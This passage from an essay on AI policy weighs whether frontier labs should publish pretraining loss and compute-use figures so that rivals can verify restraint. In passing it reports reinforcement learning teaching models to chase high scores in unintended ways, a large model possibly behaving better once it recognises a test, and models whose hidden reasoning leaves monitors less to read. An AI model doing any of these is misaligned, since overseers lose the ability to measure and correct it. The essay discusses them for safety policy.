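The second is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. 机器之心 lists several ways, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other training objectives, or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. The finished model could be just as good, and customers don't pay for low loss. To get a worse score on a capability index, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and an auditor would be more likely to notice the lie.

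The third objection is that a limit on pretraining could make models less safe. Labs might start with smaller models and use more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to seek high scores in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic compared four models that had gone through its later training at about the same time. In automated tests for misaligned behavior, where lower is better, scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest.

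Kaplan called this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognize it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. OpenAI had the opposite concern, which is also reasonable, because it found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. That would leave monitors with less to read. Kaplan replied that the models used for monitoring would improve too.

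The first two objections are stronger than the third because they don't depend on four models' test scores. Both are objections to using loss alone, which Pachocki had not proposed. Kaplan wanted to combine loss with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the labs would check the figures.

The older alternative, a limit on computing power, also has problems. Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to identify the most advanced models, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer.

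### Why a measurement is easier to answer than silence

Anthropic publicly answered OpenAI within twelve days. If OpenAI had instead quietly withheld a dangerous paper, Anthropic would not have known there was anything to answer, and OpenAI would not have known if Anthropic had then withheld one of its own.

A measurement also avoids the main difficulty with interpreting silence, which is that a lab that publishes no discovery may have made none. Everyone knows that a lab with a large language model has a figure for its loss, so if most labs publish theirs, people will reasonably wonder what the others are hiding. The labs could also agree to publish every three months. In the earlier model of a technological leader that shares discoveries on a schedule, an honest leader could miss a date because it had discovered nothing. An honest lab would rarely have such an excuse for failing to report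 its loss, so a missed date would be a reliable sign of a broken promise. A false figure would be much harder to detect, and evaluators would have to test the models themselves. Each lab could give them a hash of its model in advance so that it couldn't substitute a weaker one later, but the hash wouldn't reveal a stronger model that the lab had never declared.

Publishing loss shares information, but a lab can do it without slowing down, and the figures may not reveal a real slowdown. On November 30 Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. At the rate its loss fell in 2026, it would drop by about 0.005 in six weeks, slightly less than the difference in loss between its September and November internal models. A rival looking at the curve could easily mistake the delay for an ordinary gap between training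 runs.

Figures on how a lab uses its chips might show restraint more directly. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how a lab divides its computing power, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee its AI agents. Anthropic expected its own numbers to change if labs agreed to slow down. If Alder moved half its chips from training stronger models to safety research, Birch could see the change in the next report and do the same, provided an evaluator had checked how Alder was actually using the chips.
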